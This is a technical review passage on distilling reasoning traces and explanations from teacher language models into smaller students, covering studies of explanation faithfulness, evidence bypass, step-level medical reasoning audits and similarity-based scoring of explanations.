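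To test an explanation's logic with readers, researchers would need to ask questions that have correct answers. In the refund example, they could ask whether a customer who fits explanation A might still be refused a refund. They could also remove a necessary premise from half of the explanations and see whether ratings fall. If the ratings didn't fall, a high rating for completeness would be weak evidence that an explanation is complete. Both methods would test the logic of an explanation but not its faithfulness.

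### From good ratings to learning

Another kind of objective test measures what people can do after reading. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, take their goal from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned and measurably improve their performance. They define the effect of an explanation as

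$$E = \tau_{\text{ex}} - \tau_{\text{h}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{ex}}$ is the average score on new problems of people who studied the machine's explanation, and $\tau_{\text{h}}$ is the average score of people who studied only examples. A well-liked explanation can have an effect of zero, or even a negative one.

The task was to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit. The best test is the one that splits the remaining suspects most evenly. If a test separates a fraction $p$ of equally likely suspects from the rest, its expected information in bits is

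$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits. So every problem has a best answer that doesn't depend on what people think of the explanation.

A symbolic program first learned this strategy from examples, in the form of explicit logical rules. Language models then translated the rules into plain English. Three language-model judges, two of which had also written explanations, scored the results for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and level of detail. The judges scored these explanations higher than the handwritten templates from earlier studies, and the researchers checked the top-ranked ones by hand before showing them to anyone. The reasons were exact from the start because the rules were the strategy itself, so the study mainly tested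 how well language models put correct reasons into words.

In the trial, one group learned from examples alone, another also had the language models' explanations, and a third had short explanations written by experts. Everyone practised on circuits and then also faced related problems about water flow and searching a sorted list. The language models' explanations, though highly rated, gave no advantage over examples alone. The expert explanations seemed to help people who had started with higher scores. Ai and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, so this second result in particular needs confirmation. The language models they used were large models, not distilled students.

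The failure is partly one of measurement, since the judges were language models and people might have rated the same explanations differently. But developers increasingly use such judges to select training data, including explanations for student models to copy. If the judges give high scores to detail that human learners can't use, a student model trained on the explanations they score highest will learn to write ones that score well without helping people learn. Checking for this requires a control group that gets no explanation, which neither Hendriks and colleagues nor Bhambri and colleagues included.

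## Training experiments on what students take from a teacher's explanations

Bhambri and colleagues suspected that a student learns the format of a trace and ignores its meaning. Other researchers have tested what students learn by changing one feature of the training, such as the order of the words in an explanation, and comparing otherwise identical students. Many of these experiments measure only how many answers the students get right, so they show which parts of an explanation help training but not whether the explanation is good.

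### Explanations with the words out of order

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, asked why explanations help small students. They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each question with its correct answer, and it wrote explanations averaging about 36 tokens. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, and the questions came from three multiple-choice datasets of common-sense reasoning. The researchers put the explanation before or after the answer in the training text, then damaged it in various ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three students.

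| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Answer, then explanation | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens, shuffled | 72.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
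| Answer, then 15 words similar to it | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Every student did better when the explanation came after the answer than when it came before. Students trained this way write the explanation only after answering, so their higher accuracy can't come from reasoning in it. Shuffling the explanations lowered their accuracy by at most 3 points. In the printed example, the shuffled sentence is nearly the original in reverse, so most neighbouring words stay together. But the 15 key tokens also worked just as well in a jumbled order.

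To find the key tokens, the researchers trained a GPT-2 student to explain before answering and estimated how strongly each token of the explanation affected the answer. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, the key tokens begin "B because body builders more strength". Training on words chosen only for their similarity to the answer gave no improvement over training on answers alone, so the content of the explanation mattered. The students probably learned which ideas connect a question to its answer, and didn't need sentences to do that.

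Wadhwa and colleagues also paid people to choose up to 15 words in each QuaRel explanation that were necessary to answer the question. Students trained on those words averaged 73.4 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent for students trained on the automatically chosen tokens. This suggests that the words readers consider important are not quite the ones that train a student best. But the readers left out about 40 per cent of the automatically chosen tokens, so their selections may have contained too little.

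Shuffling did far more damage when the explanation came before the answer. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent, but these students averaged 33 per cent. They must often have failed to give a valid answer. A student trained this way has to generate jumbled words before it can answer, and its answer then depends on them.

Recent reasoning models also write their trace before the answer, so the harmlessness of shuffling explanations that follow the answer is weak evidence about them. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) is closer to current practice. Its students learned to operate websites from a teacher's recorded sessions, which included passages of reasoning averaging about 1,000 characters. Students trained on the full passages completed 41.5 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 33.6 per cent for those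 trained without them. Cutting each passage off at 500 characters reduced success to 31.0 per cent, and cutting it off at 250 reduced it to 26.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that students trained on truncated reasoning learn to stop reasoning partway through, which may be worse than not reasoning at all.

Both studies measure accuracy. In the shuffling experiment, a student trained on the answer followed by scrambled words would presumably produce scrambled words when asked to explain, but it would still answer nearly as well as one trained on proper sentences. So higher accuracy after training on explanations isn't evidence that a student can explain its answers.

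### Explanations written backwards from the answer

The teacher in the shuffling experiment had the answers before it wrote its explanations. When a teacher can't solve a problem, engineers often show it the answer too and ask for reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* measures how much this practice harms distillation.

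The researchers used one model, Qwen3-8B, as both teacher and student. The model wrote two sets of traces for the same 935 mathematics problems, one from the problem alone and one after being shown the answer and asked to reach it. The researchers kept only traces that ended in the correct answer, trained one copy of the model on each set with identical settings, and tested both copies on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They later added versions with other instructions.

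| How the teacher wrote the traces | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 95.1 |
| Without seeing the answer, then cut to the length of the answer-shown traces | 95.0 |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first and state it at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, with either of two neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

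The model scored 95.2 per cent before this training. Training on traces written without the answer barely changed that score, while training on traces written under a request to reach a known answer lowered it by 16.2 points. The score didn't fall on the easiest problems in MATH-500, but it fell by 27.2 points on the much harder problems from the AIME competition. The answer-shown traces were shorter, but this doesn't explain the loss, since cutting the other traces to match did no harm. Merely showing the teacher the answer also did little harm. Instructing the teacher to derive the answer first recovered 73 per cent of the loss, and the neutral instructions recovered more.

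When the teacher could see the answer, it stated it in the first fifth of the trace in 47.4 per cent of cases, compared with 26.6 per cent when it had to find the answer itself. To test whether these early statements harmed the student's learning, the researchers divided the answer-shown traces into 438 that gave the answer in the first fifth and 497 that gave it later or not at all, and trained a student on each group. In one training run, the student trained on the early-answer traces scored 64.2 per cent and the other scored 86.2 per cent.

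The two groups contained different problems, which might have explained the gap. To check this, the researchers trained two more students on the same two groups, using traces written without the answer. These students scored 94.0 and 94.8 per cent. With the small difference between these controls subtracted, the gap due to the early-answer traces averaged 16.9 points over three runs.

They then deleted from each early-answer trace the one line where the answer first appeared, typically 1.4 per cent of the text. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8 per cent, which reversed most of the drop, so the rest of the text must have contained much usable working. One line plausibly matters so much because the training loss penalises the student for not predicting the answer at a point where a student that hasn't been told it cannot know it. The student learns to guess there, and everything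 it writes afterwards follows from the guess.

The researchers found losses of 14.8 and 10.2 points when teachers from two other model families wrote the traces for Qwen3-8B. They also found a loss of about 9 points on programming tasks. The evidence is weakest for the usual case of a large teacher and a smaller student from the same family. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-8B's traces, the loss averaged 6.9 points, but the three runs gave losses of 16.8 and 4.0 points and a gain of 0.2. Two multiple-choice tests showed no clear loss. That may be why explanations from a teacher that knew the answers still helped Wadhwa's students, whose questions were all multiple-choice.

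A justification written backwards from the answer can be a good explanation but a poor record of how to find the answer. For example, "No, because 17 × 23 = 391" is a short, true and logically sufficient answer to whether 391 is prime, but it doesn't help with 437 because it doesn't show how anyone found the 17. A record of trying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and then 17 would show a method that also works for 437, though most readers would prefer the short version. The study measured only accuracy and where the answer appeared, so it does not show how readers would have rated either set of traces. Readers did give fairly high ratings to Hendriks and colleagues' student models, whose teacher had also seen the answers.

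*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) shows how completely a student can adopt this kind of tidy writing. The teacher, Kimi K3, was given the recorded product of each reaction and wrote 40,000 traces that seldom backtracked on an earlier step. Before training, the student, Qwen3-8B, backtracked in every trace, 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. After training, it backtracked 0.27 times per 1,000 tokens, nearly the same rate as in the teacher's traces (0.23).

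The teacher may have rarely backtracked because it knew the product, but its prompt also asked for a concise trace under fixed headings, and the researchers did not separate the two causes. Readers might well prefer the student's new traces, given how badly they rated R1's long, hesitant ones. Unlike its teacher, though, the student has to predict products it hasn't seen, and its traces may now omit backtracking that it needs.

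### More accurate answers that depend less on the evidence

So far, the students have copied finished text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores it token by token. Suppose the student has written $y_1, \dots, y_N$ in response to a question. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over every possible next token, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give it after the question and the student's text so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, that token adds about 1.7 to the sum. A token that the teacher likes and the student would almost never write adds almost nothing by itself. The training therefore mainly corrects what the student already tends to write.

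Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested whether students trained this way still use the documents they are supposed to answer from. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered questions about scientific papers from the QASPER dataset. For each question, the researchers made a second version of the paper, changing the fact that determined the answer and every mention that depended on it. They might replace one method's name with another's, or change "improves" to "degrades". They checked that each edited paper supported only the new answer, then had the student answer the question separately from each version.

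They call it evidence bypass when a student answers correctly from the original paper and gives the same answer from the edited one. The bypass rate is the share of a student's originally correct answers that stay the same after the edit.

The researchers also split the students' responses into separate claims and measured the share of relevant claims that the paper supported. All figures in the table are percentages.

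| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Bypass rate | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's traces | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| On-policy, paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |

Among the standard methods, on-policy distillation improved accuracy on the original papers the most, but it also worsened the other measures the most. Ordinary training on the teacher's traces had the same effects to a lesser degree. Accuracy on paraphrased papers rose about as much as on the originals, so the students hadn't simply become more sensitive to altered text. When the researchers deleted the necessary evidence, the student correctly declined to answer in 14.4 per cent of cases, down from 22.0 per cent.

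Distillation increased bypass most on questions where the untrained student already strongly preferred the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured this preference without showing the student the paper, then divided the questions into quarters by its strength. The bypass rate rose by 5 points in the quarter with the weakest preference and by 20 points in the quarter with the strongest.

The training data is part of the problem. If each question appears with only one paper, a student that memorises the answer can have exactly the same training loss as one that reads the paper, so the loss does not favour reading. To address this, the researchers trained the student on both the original and edited versions of each paper and penalised it unless it clearly preferred each version's own answer (last row of the table). This recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on edited papers and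 kept 85 per cent of the gain on the originals.

Showing the teacher which passage contained the crucial evidence worked better still. The student's accuracy rose to 60.6 per cent on the originals and 52.6 per cent on the edited papers, the bypass rate fell to 14.8 per cent, and 76.0 per cent of claims had support. A student can therefore become more accurate while also paying more attention to the evidence. In the mathematics experiment, showing the teacher the answer did a lot of damage. Extra information probably helped here partly because this teacher only scored what the student wrote, so it could not put an answer into the text before the student had a basis for it. The method requires someone to mark the crucial passage in every training document.

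The share of supported claims is the only measure in this study that directly concerns explanations. It fell by 12.8 points under on-policy distillation. Human experts who checked a separate subset without knowing which method had produced the text also found errors in more steps (38.3 per cent, up from 28.5). This is a loss of agreement with the source document, and Xu and colleagues say they did not verify the students' internal reasoning. The bypass rate is still a warning about faithfulness, because citing a passage as the reason for an answer misleads the reader if the student would have given the same answer had the passage said something else.

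### What carries over to new problems

A student that copied only its teacher's phrases might fall back on its old habits when it met unfamiliar questions. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* tests this on distilled students with the benchmarks AIME24, which contains competition mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult science questions. The researchers compared each sentence's probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities,

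$$p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big),$$

so that long sentences don't score lower merely for being long.

The method attributes a sentence to the teacher if, for example, the sentence has a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.2 under the original student. If both gave it 0.3 and the distilled student gives it 0.7, the method labels it "boosted", meaning that distillation strengthened something both models might already have written. At a typical point in a solution, more than 70 per cent of the sentences were of these two types. Sentences attributed to the teacher were most common near the beginning, where the student analyses the question and plans its work, so the students carried their teacher's behaviour into new problems.

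In two small students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers, and boosted sentences were more common in incorrect ones. This doesn't prove that writing like the teacher makes an answer right, because the students might write more teacher-like sentences on easy problems. The researchers therefore also used the method to choose training data, selecting the R1 solution with the most teacher sentences from several for each problem. The resulting student averaged 58.7 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.2 per cent for random selection. But choosing the longest solution gave 57.9 per cent, so length could account for much of the benefit.

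Whatever its cause, this gain is in accuracy. The method shows which model was likely to write a sentence, but not whether the sentence is true or describes how the student reached its answer. A student could learn R1's habit of stating a plan without following it.

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable view of what students inherit. The title's first phrase is a Chinese idiom about a man who imitates how people walk in the city of Handan and forgets his own way of walking. The researchers correlated the length of models' reasoning traces with the time people took on the same problems, including arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes. People take longer over harder problems, so a high correlation means that a model writes more on problems people find hard.

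The correlation averaged 0.64 for the teacher, R1, but was 0.34 for its six distilled students. It was 0.53 for the baselines, which are instruction-tuned versions of the models the students derive from. The difference between teacher and students is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), while the difference between students and baselines is clearer (p = 0.011). Yet the students were more accurate than the baselines (90.0 against 85.7 per cent). They wrote about as much as R1 overall, but tended to write more on different problems.

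To explain this, Hu and colleagues propose that a student multiplies the length of its old answers by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. That can't be the cause of the lower correlation, because they calculated it from the logarithm of trace length. Since $\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C$, multiplying every length $C$ by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. The factor comes from comparing models' average token use per correct answer, and lengths on individual problems must have changed less regularly.

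These results are compatible with the findings about teacher sentences. A student may continue a half-finished solution much as the teacher would and still stop at the wrong point. Hu and colleagues measured only length, so the correlation with human effort doesn't show whether a trace contains sound reasoning or padding. Researchers also disagree about whether trace length reflects real computation. In practice, readers can conclude only that a long trace from a distilled student is a less reliable sign of a hard problem than a long trace from R1.

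### Scoring explanations by their likeness to the teacher's

In *Causal Distillation*, Muhebwa and Osman (2025) trained three students with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters to write explanations like those of their teacher, GPT-4. The teacher explained why evidence from Wikipedia supported or contradicted claims about the climate, using a dataset of 1,535 claims. The students received the correct label along with the claim and the evidence, so their explanations might justify the label well or badly, but couldn't be faithful accounts of how the students had worked it out.

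To score the explanations, Muhebwa and Osman introduced Causal Explanation Coherence (CEC). A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the vectors for the student's sentences and $a_1, \dots, a_m$ those for the teacher's, then

$$\text{CEC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \cos(g_i, a_j) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i \cos(a_j, g_i)\right).$$

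The metric compares each sentence with its closest match in the other text, and the cosine similarity is near 1 when the two have similar meanings. The students scored 0.910, 0.895 and 0.860. Muhebwa and Osman take these scores as confirmation that the students learned complex causal reasoning from the teacher.

A flawed explanation can still reach such scores. Suppose the teacher gives two reasons and the student repeats only one. If the student's sentence has a similarity of 0.95 to the reason it repeats and 0.60 to the other, because both are about the climate, the first average is 0.95 and the second is 0.775. The CEC is then 0.86, although half of the reasoning is missing. Reordering the student's sentences also leaves the score unchanged. A sentence that reverses cause and effect uses nearly the same words as the correct one, so its vector may be very similar.

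Muhebwa and Osman report that their students did make such errors. Some explanations skipped the steps between a cause and its effect, and others gave rising temperatures as the cause of carbon dioxide emissions. They also acknowledge that CEC does not check facts. In their statistical test, CEC scores were much higher than those of an older similarity measure, BERTScore, but this doesn't show that CEC is a better measure, and both ranked the three students in the same order. They claim that CEC agrees better with human judgements but report no human ratings. They also give no scores for the students before distillation, so the effect of the training is unknown.

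In their printed example, a small change in wording introduces an error. The teacher wrote that summer sea ice may disappear "during the 21st century", and the student wrote that it may cease to exist "by the 21st century". The student's sentence is just as easy to read and would score almost as well for similarity, but it dates the disappearance to a time that has already passed.

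## Audits of what students write

An audit, unlike a similarity score such as CEC, checks each claim in a student's explanation against an outside standard, such as medical knowledge or a calculation. Two audits from 2026 had opposite results. In one, distillation made a student's answers to medical questions more accurate but its reasoning less accurate. In the other, a student's explanations of statistical estimates passed almost every check. The difference comes partly from the standards and partly from how much knowledge each student needed to meet them.

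### Better medical answers with worse reasons

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* compared the model Qwen3-8B before and after distillation. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote reasoning traces for multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, taken from the MedQA dataset. The researchers kept the traces that ended in the right answer, trained Qwen3-8B on them, and tested it on 1,273 new questions.

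Software cut each of the student's traces into steps, starting a new step at every numbered line. If a trace had no numbered list, each paragraph counted as a step. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged the steps one at a time. It saw the question, the options, the right answer and a single step, so a convincing overall story could not influence it. Its instructions were to ignore tone, fluency and signs of confidence and to decide only whether the medical content was wrong. It could also answer "uncertain", and the error rate leaves those steps out:

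$$\text{error rate} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{correct}}}.$$

| | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% | |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | |
| Steps judged correct | 7,081 | 4,058 | 5,700 |
| Steps judged wrong | 3,117 | 4,113 | 1,194 |
| Error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

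After distillation, the student wrote shorter traces with more errors. The average trace went from 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 wrong ones to 3.2 of each. A developer who looked only at the usual measures would have missed this, because the student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than before.

The researchers explain the better answers by how the 64 votes moved. If the right option has 30 votes and a wrong one has 34, moving three votes changes the outcome. The right option had been the runner-up on 196 questions, and distillation made it the winner on 123 of them. The right option's average share of the votes rose only from 71.4 to 76.2 per cent, about half the rise in voted accuracy. The student could therefore gain a lot of accuracy by giving slightly more votes to options it already favoured, without learning much new medicine.

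The error rate still rose, from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent, on the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly in the audited trace. A trace can, for example, wrongly rule out a disease and still reach the right option if that disease was not the answer. If engineers used this student as the next teacher, the usual practice of keeping traces with correct answers would let through many false steps.

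The student's error rate was 20 percentage points higher after distillation, but it used cautious words such as "may" or "likely" about as often as before, so its wording gave readers little warning of the increase. These words did help readers compare steps within a trace, because steps that contained them were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps, both before and after distillation.

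The audit measures only factual correctness, so it leaves open whether the steps were faithful.

### Whether to trust the judge

The researchers rely on the increase in the error rate after distillation, since the same judge assessed both versions on the same questions. They don't claim that half of the student's steps are really false, even though its measured error rate was 50 per cent. They also tried two smaller judges on 500 of the questions. With the instruction to ignore style, GLM-4-32B put the error rate at 9.7 per cent before distillation and 17.3 after, and Hunyuan-A13B put it at 18.2 and 26.0. Both found more errors after distillation, but they left more than half of the steps unlabelled. If all the unlabelled steps were correct, the increases shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points, so these two judges add only weak support. Kimi-K2.6 left about 9 per cent of steps unlabelled, and its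 increase stays at about 18 points whether those steps count as right or wrong.

The student wrote smoother prose after distillation, which could also have affected the judgments. To test this, the researchers had Kimi-K2.6 rewrite the original student's steps as flowing prose and the distilled student's steps as numbered outlines, then judge them again. The error rates were 26.1 and 47.7 per cent respectively, so smooth prose doesn't explain the gap. An independent rewriter would have made this check stronger. Style does affect some judges. Without the instruction to ignore it, GLM-4-32B's gap nearly doubled, from 7.7 to 14.3 points.

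Hiding the right answer from Kimi-K2.6 also left most of the gap in place, with error rates of 28.8 and 46.2 per cent. But errors in steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses now rose only from 33.2 to 43.3 per cent, which could be chance. When the judge could see the answer, they had doubled, from 31.1 to 61.8 per cent. The judge had probably marked some reasonable hypotheses as wrong because they weren't the final answer.

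A clinician then labelled 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rates were 27.4 per cent for the student before distillation, 40.7 per cent after it and 2.4 per cent for the teacher. These estimates aren't fully independent of the language-model judge, because the researchers weighted the clinician's labels to match the judge's overall mix of labels. That mix already contained more errors for the distilled student, so even a clinician who agreed only moderately with the judge would tend to reproduce its ranking. The teacher's low rate also suggests that Kimi-K2.6, whose labels gave a rate of 17.3 per cent, labelled too many steps as errors.

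*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* found other weaknesses in such judges. It used three judges to check whether small models' news summaries stuck to the article. As a control, it paired 30 summaries with the wrong articles, and the judges rejected them all. This shows that the judges notice gross mismatches, but not that they would catch one invented detail in an otherwise accurate summary. When the judges saw only the first 1,200 characters of each article, they marked true statements as unsupported, which made a distilled student look much less reliable than it was. Adding or removing one model's summaries from a batch could also change other models' faithfulness scores by several points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap in the medical audit is much larger than these shifts.

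### Where the effect shrinks

The researchers repeated the audit with other students and questions. The table gives accuracy and error rate, in per cent, before and after distillation.

| Questions | Student | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (500 questions) | Qwen3-8B | 71.6 → 76.6 | 31.0 → 50.1 |
| MedQA (500 questions) | Qwen3-14B | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| MedQA (500 questions) | Qwen3-32B | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
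| MedQA (500 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| MedQA (500 questions) | Mistral-7B | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| MedMCQA (medical) | Qwen3-8B | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| MedBullets5 (clinical cases) | Qwen3-8B | 53.4 → 57.4 | 65.5 → 78.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Qwen3-8B | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen3-8B | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |

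Reasoning quality fell less in larger students, although it fell slightly more in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 14-billion one. It also fell less when the teacher was weaker. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student's reasoning error rate on the full MedQA test rose to 41.1 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent under the stronger teacher. On MedMCQA, the reasoning got worse without any gain in accuracy, so the errors were not simply a trade-off for more correct answers.

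The error rate barely changed on school science questions. The student could already answer most of them correctly, and the explanations were short and closely tied to the answers.

Mathematics looks like a milder case of the same problem, although the researchers also treat it as outside the effect because the teacher's steps there contained more errors (8.8 per cent) than the untrained student's. The distilled student's steps contained more errors than either, as they did in medicine, and the increase is statistically clear. Kimi-K2.6 rated 13.5 per cent of the distilled student's steps as uncertain, compared with 0.7 per cent before distillation. Even if all of those steps were correct, the error rate would still have risen by 3.1 points.

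Mistral-7B is the only student whose steps seem to have improved substantially. It started with much lower accuracy than the others, and the researchers suggest that training gave it medical competence it had lacked. However, the judge was uncertain about 14.9 per cent of its steps after distillation and almost none before. If all of those steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 56.7 per cent, the same as before distillation.

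The researchers conclude from these cases that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student can write like an expert without the knowledge behind each claim.

### A student that explains an estimate as a sum

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, gave their student a task in which every claim has a definite value to match. They wanted to know how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a pupil's chance of going to a four-year college. A statistical model estimated this from records of 9,167 pupils in the United States, and a further procedure split each estimate into parts:

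$$\hat f(x) = g_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $g_0$ is the average estimate over all pupils, $g_j$ is the contribution of one characteristic, $g_{jk}$ is what a pair of characteristics adds beyond their separate contributions (an interaction), and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Pan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a pupil's predicted chance of going to college:

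$$0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 - 0.02 + 0.01.$$

The average is 0.23. Strong earlier results in mathematics raise it to 0.32, and a low family income lowers it to 0.30. The listed characteristics don't explain the remaining 0.01.

To find how much a characteristic such as income contributes, the procedure divides the characteristic's range into narrow windows. Within each window, it measures how much the model's estimate changes on average, using only the pupils whose values fall in it. It adds up these changes to form a curve and shifts the curve so that its average is zero. The procedure kept one interaction, between mathematics results and school climate.

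A large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote each sum out as prose. It could cite at most five contributions and interpret them only with stock phrases derived from the statistical model, such as that lower mathematics results go with larger benefits. Software checked every text and had faulty ones repaired before they entered the training data. The student model, a version of Google's Gemma with about two billion active parameters, learned from roughly 7,300 of these texts. It saw only a pupil's characteristics and had to produce the estimate, the sum, the prose and a recommendation by itself.

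The audit checks whether the stated terms add up to the stated estimate. It also checks that every characteristic in the sum appears in the prose with the pupil's own value and the right contribution, and that the prose contains no number from anywhere else. Separate checks compare the student's reasons and recommendations with those of the statistical model. The table gives the results for 1,834 pupils who were not in the training data.

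| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The stated terms add up | 99.7% |
| The prose passes every check against the stated sum | 98.8% |
| The main reason matches the statistical model's | 80.6% |
| Overlap between the two sets of reasons | 77% |
| The explanation cites the interaction | 16%, against 28% for the statistical model |
| The recommendation matches | 98.1% |

The 98.8 per cent is impressive, and most of the failures were small slips, such as a direction word that didn't match the sign of a contribution. But this check only compares the prose with the sum the student itself wrote. For one pupil in five, the student gave a different main reason from the statistical model. The agreement on recommendations is also less meaningful than it seems, because the student recommended the course to everyone, including all 34 pupils for whom the statistical model advised against it.

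In one printed example, the statistical model estimated a benefit of 0.2150 and the student estimated 0.3292. For this pupil, the interaction between a high mathematics score and a poor school climate lowered the statistical model's estimate by 0.0156. The student instead gave the interaction as the main reason for a large benefit, with a contribution of +0.0731. Its sum still adds up:

$$0.2289 + 0.0731 - 0.0463 + 0.0383 + 0.0306 + 0.0147 - 0.0101 = 0.3292.$$

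The last term before the equals sign is the unexplained remainder. The student also writes that term and can use it to make any set of contributions add up, so passing this check is little evidence that the contributions are right. Pan and colleagues note that the student's estimate was unusually far off for this pupil.

The student often left out the interaction. This also misleads readers, because anyone who sees only separate contributions will assume that each characteristic has the same effect whatever the others are. The format doesn't seem to make this omission unavoidable. In a simulation where the interaction was strong and the training estimates were exact, the student mentioned the interaction for 79 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent in the texts it learned from.

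#### Good narration of bad estimates

Pan and colleagues generated the data in the same simulation, so they knew the true treatment effect for every person. One student model learned from the true effects, and another learned from estimates made with the statistical method the researchers used on the real pupils. The results below are for a setting in which the treatment benefits 97 per cent of people.

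| | Trained on true effects | Trained on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that pass the audit of the prose | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Correlation of the student's estimates with the truth | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Cited characteristics that have no bearing on the effect | 0% | 26% |
| Harmed people for whom the student recommends treatment | 29% | 100% |

The second student wrote as well as the first but recommended the treatment to everyone it would harm. Most of this error came from the statistical method, which already recommended treatment for 93 per cent of those people. Pan and colleagues conclude that fluency is no evidence of correctness. Their figures support the same conclusion about passing the audit, since both students' explanations passed equally often. An explanation can be readable and consistent, with every number in the right place, even when the estimate behind it is wrong.

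The audit checks what the student writes against the statistical model's sum. The student may arrive at its estimate in some other way, so the audit doesn't measure faithfulness to the student either. One could test this faithfulness by changing only a pupil's family income and checking whether the student's estimate moves by the amount its stated contributions imply.

### Students compared with their teachers

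*The Oracle and The Prism* (Zhang, 2025) reports a case where a student's explanations seem to be better than its teacher's, so students may be able to do more than copy. The teacher, FLAN-T5-XXL, has 11 billion parameters and wrote short explanations of why a user might like a film or a local business. Nobody checked the claims in these explanations. The student, BART-Base, has 140 million parameters. Thirty postgraduates rated, from 1 to 5, how well explanations were grounded in the user's history. The student scored 4.12 for films and 4.06 for businesses, while the teacher scored 2.92 and 2.87.

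For one user, the teacher wrote that *Back to the Future* was based on *The Wizard of Oz*. The student described *Back to the Future* as a 1985 science fiction film that suited the user's interest in the genre. Zhang suggests that a small model can't reproduce all of its teacher's outputs, so it learns the common patterns and treats the more unusual fabrications as noise. This is plausible because a false claim that appears in one training text gives the student little to generalise from, whereas "this is a comedy, and you watch comedies" fits thousands of texts.

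But BART-Base also beat the teacher before any distillation, scoring 3.20 for films. It wrote sentences such as "Back to the Future is a great movie", which makes almost no factual claims. So part of the student's lead may come from making safer claims, and part from the weakness of this particular teacher. The student could still invent things. When the researchers gave it a random film, Akira Kurosawa's *Seven Samurai*, it described a comedy about sex and relationships. Zhang considers this a useful sign that the recommendation was bad, but a user who doesn't know the film couldn't tell that the description was wrong. The explanations also can't be relied on to show why the system recommended a film, because a separate ranking system chooses the film and the student receives only its title and the user's history.

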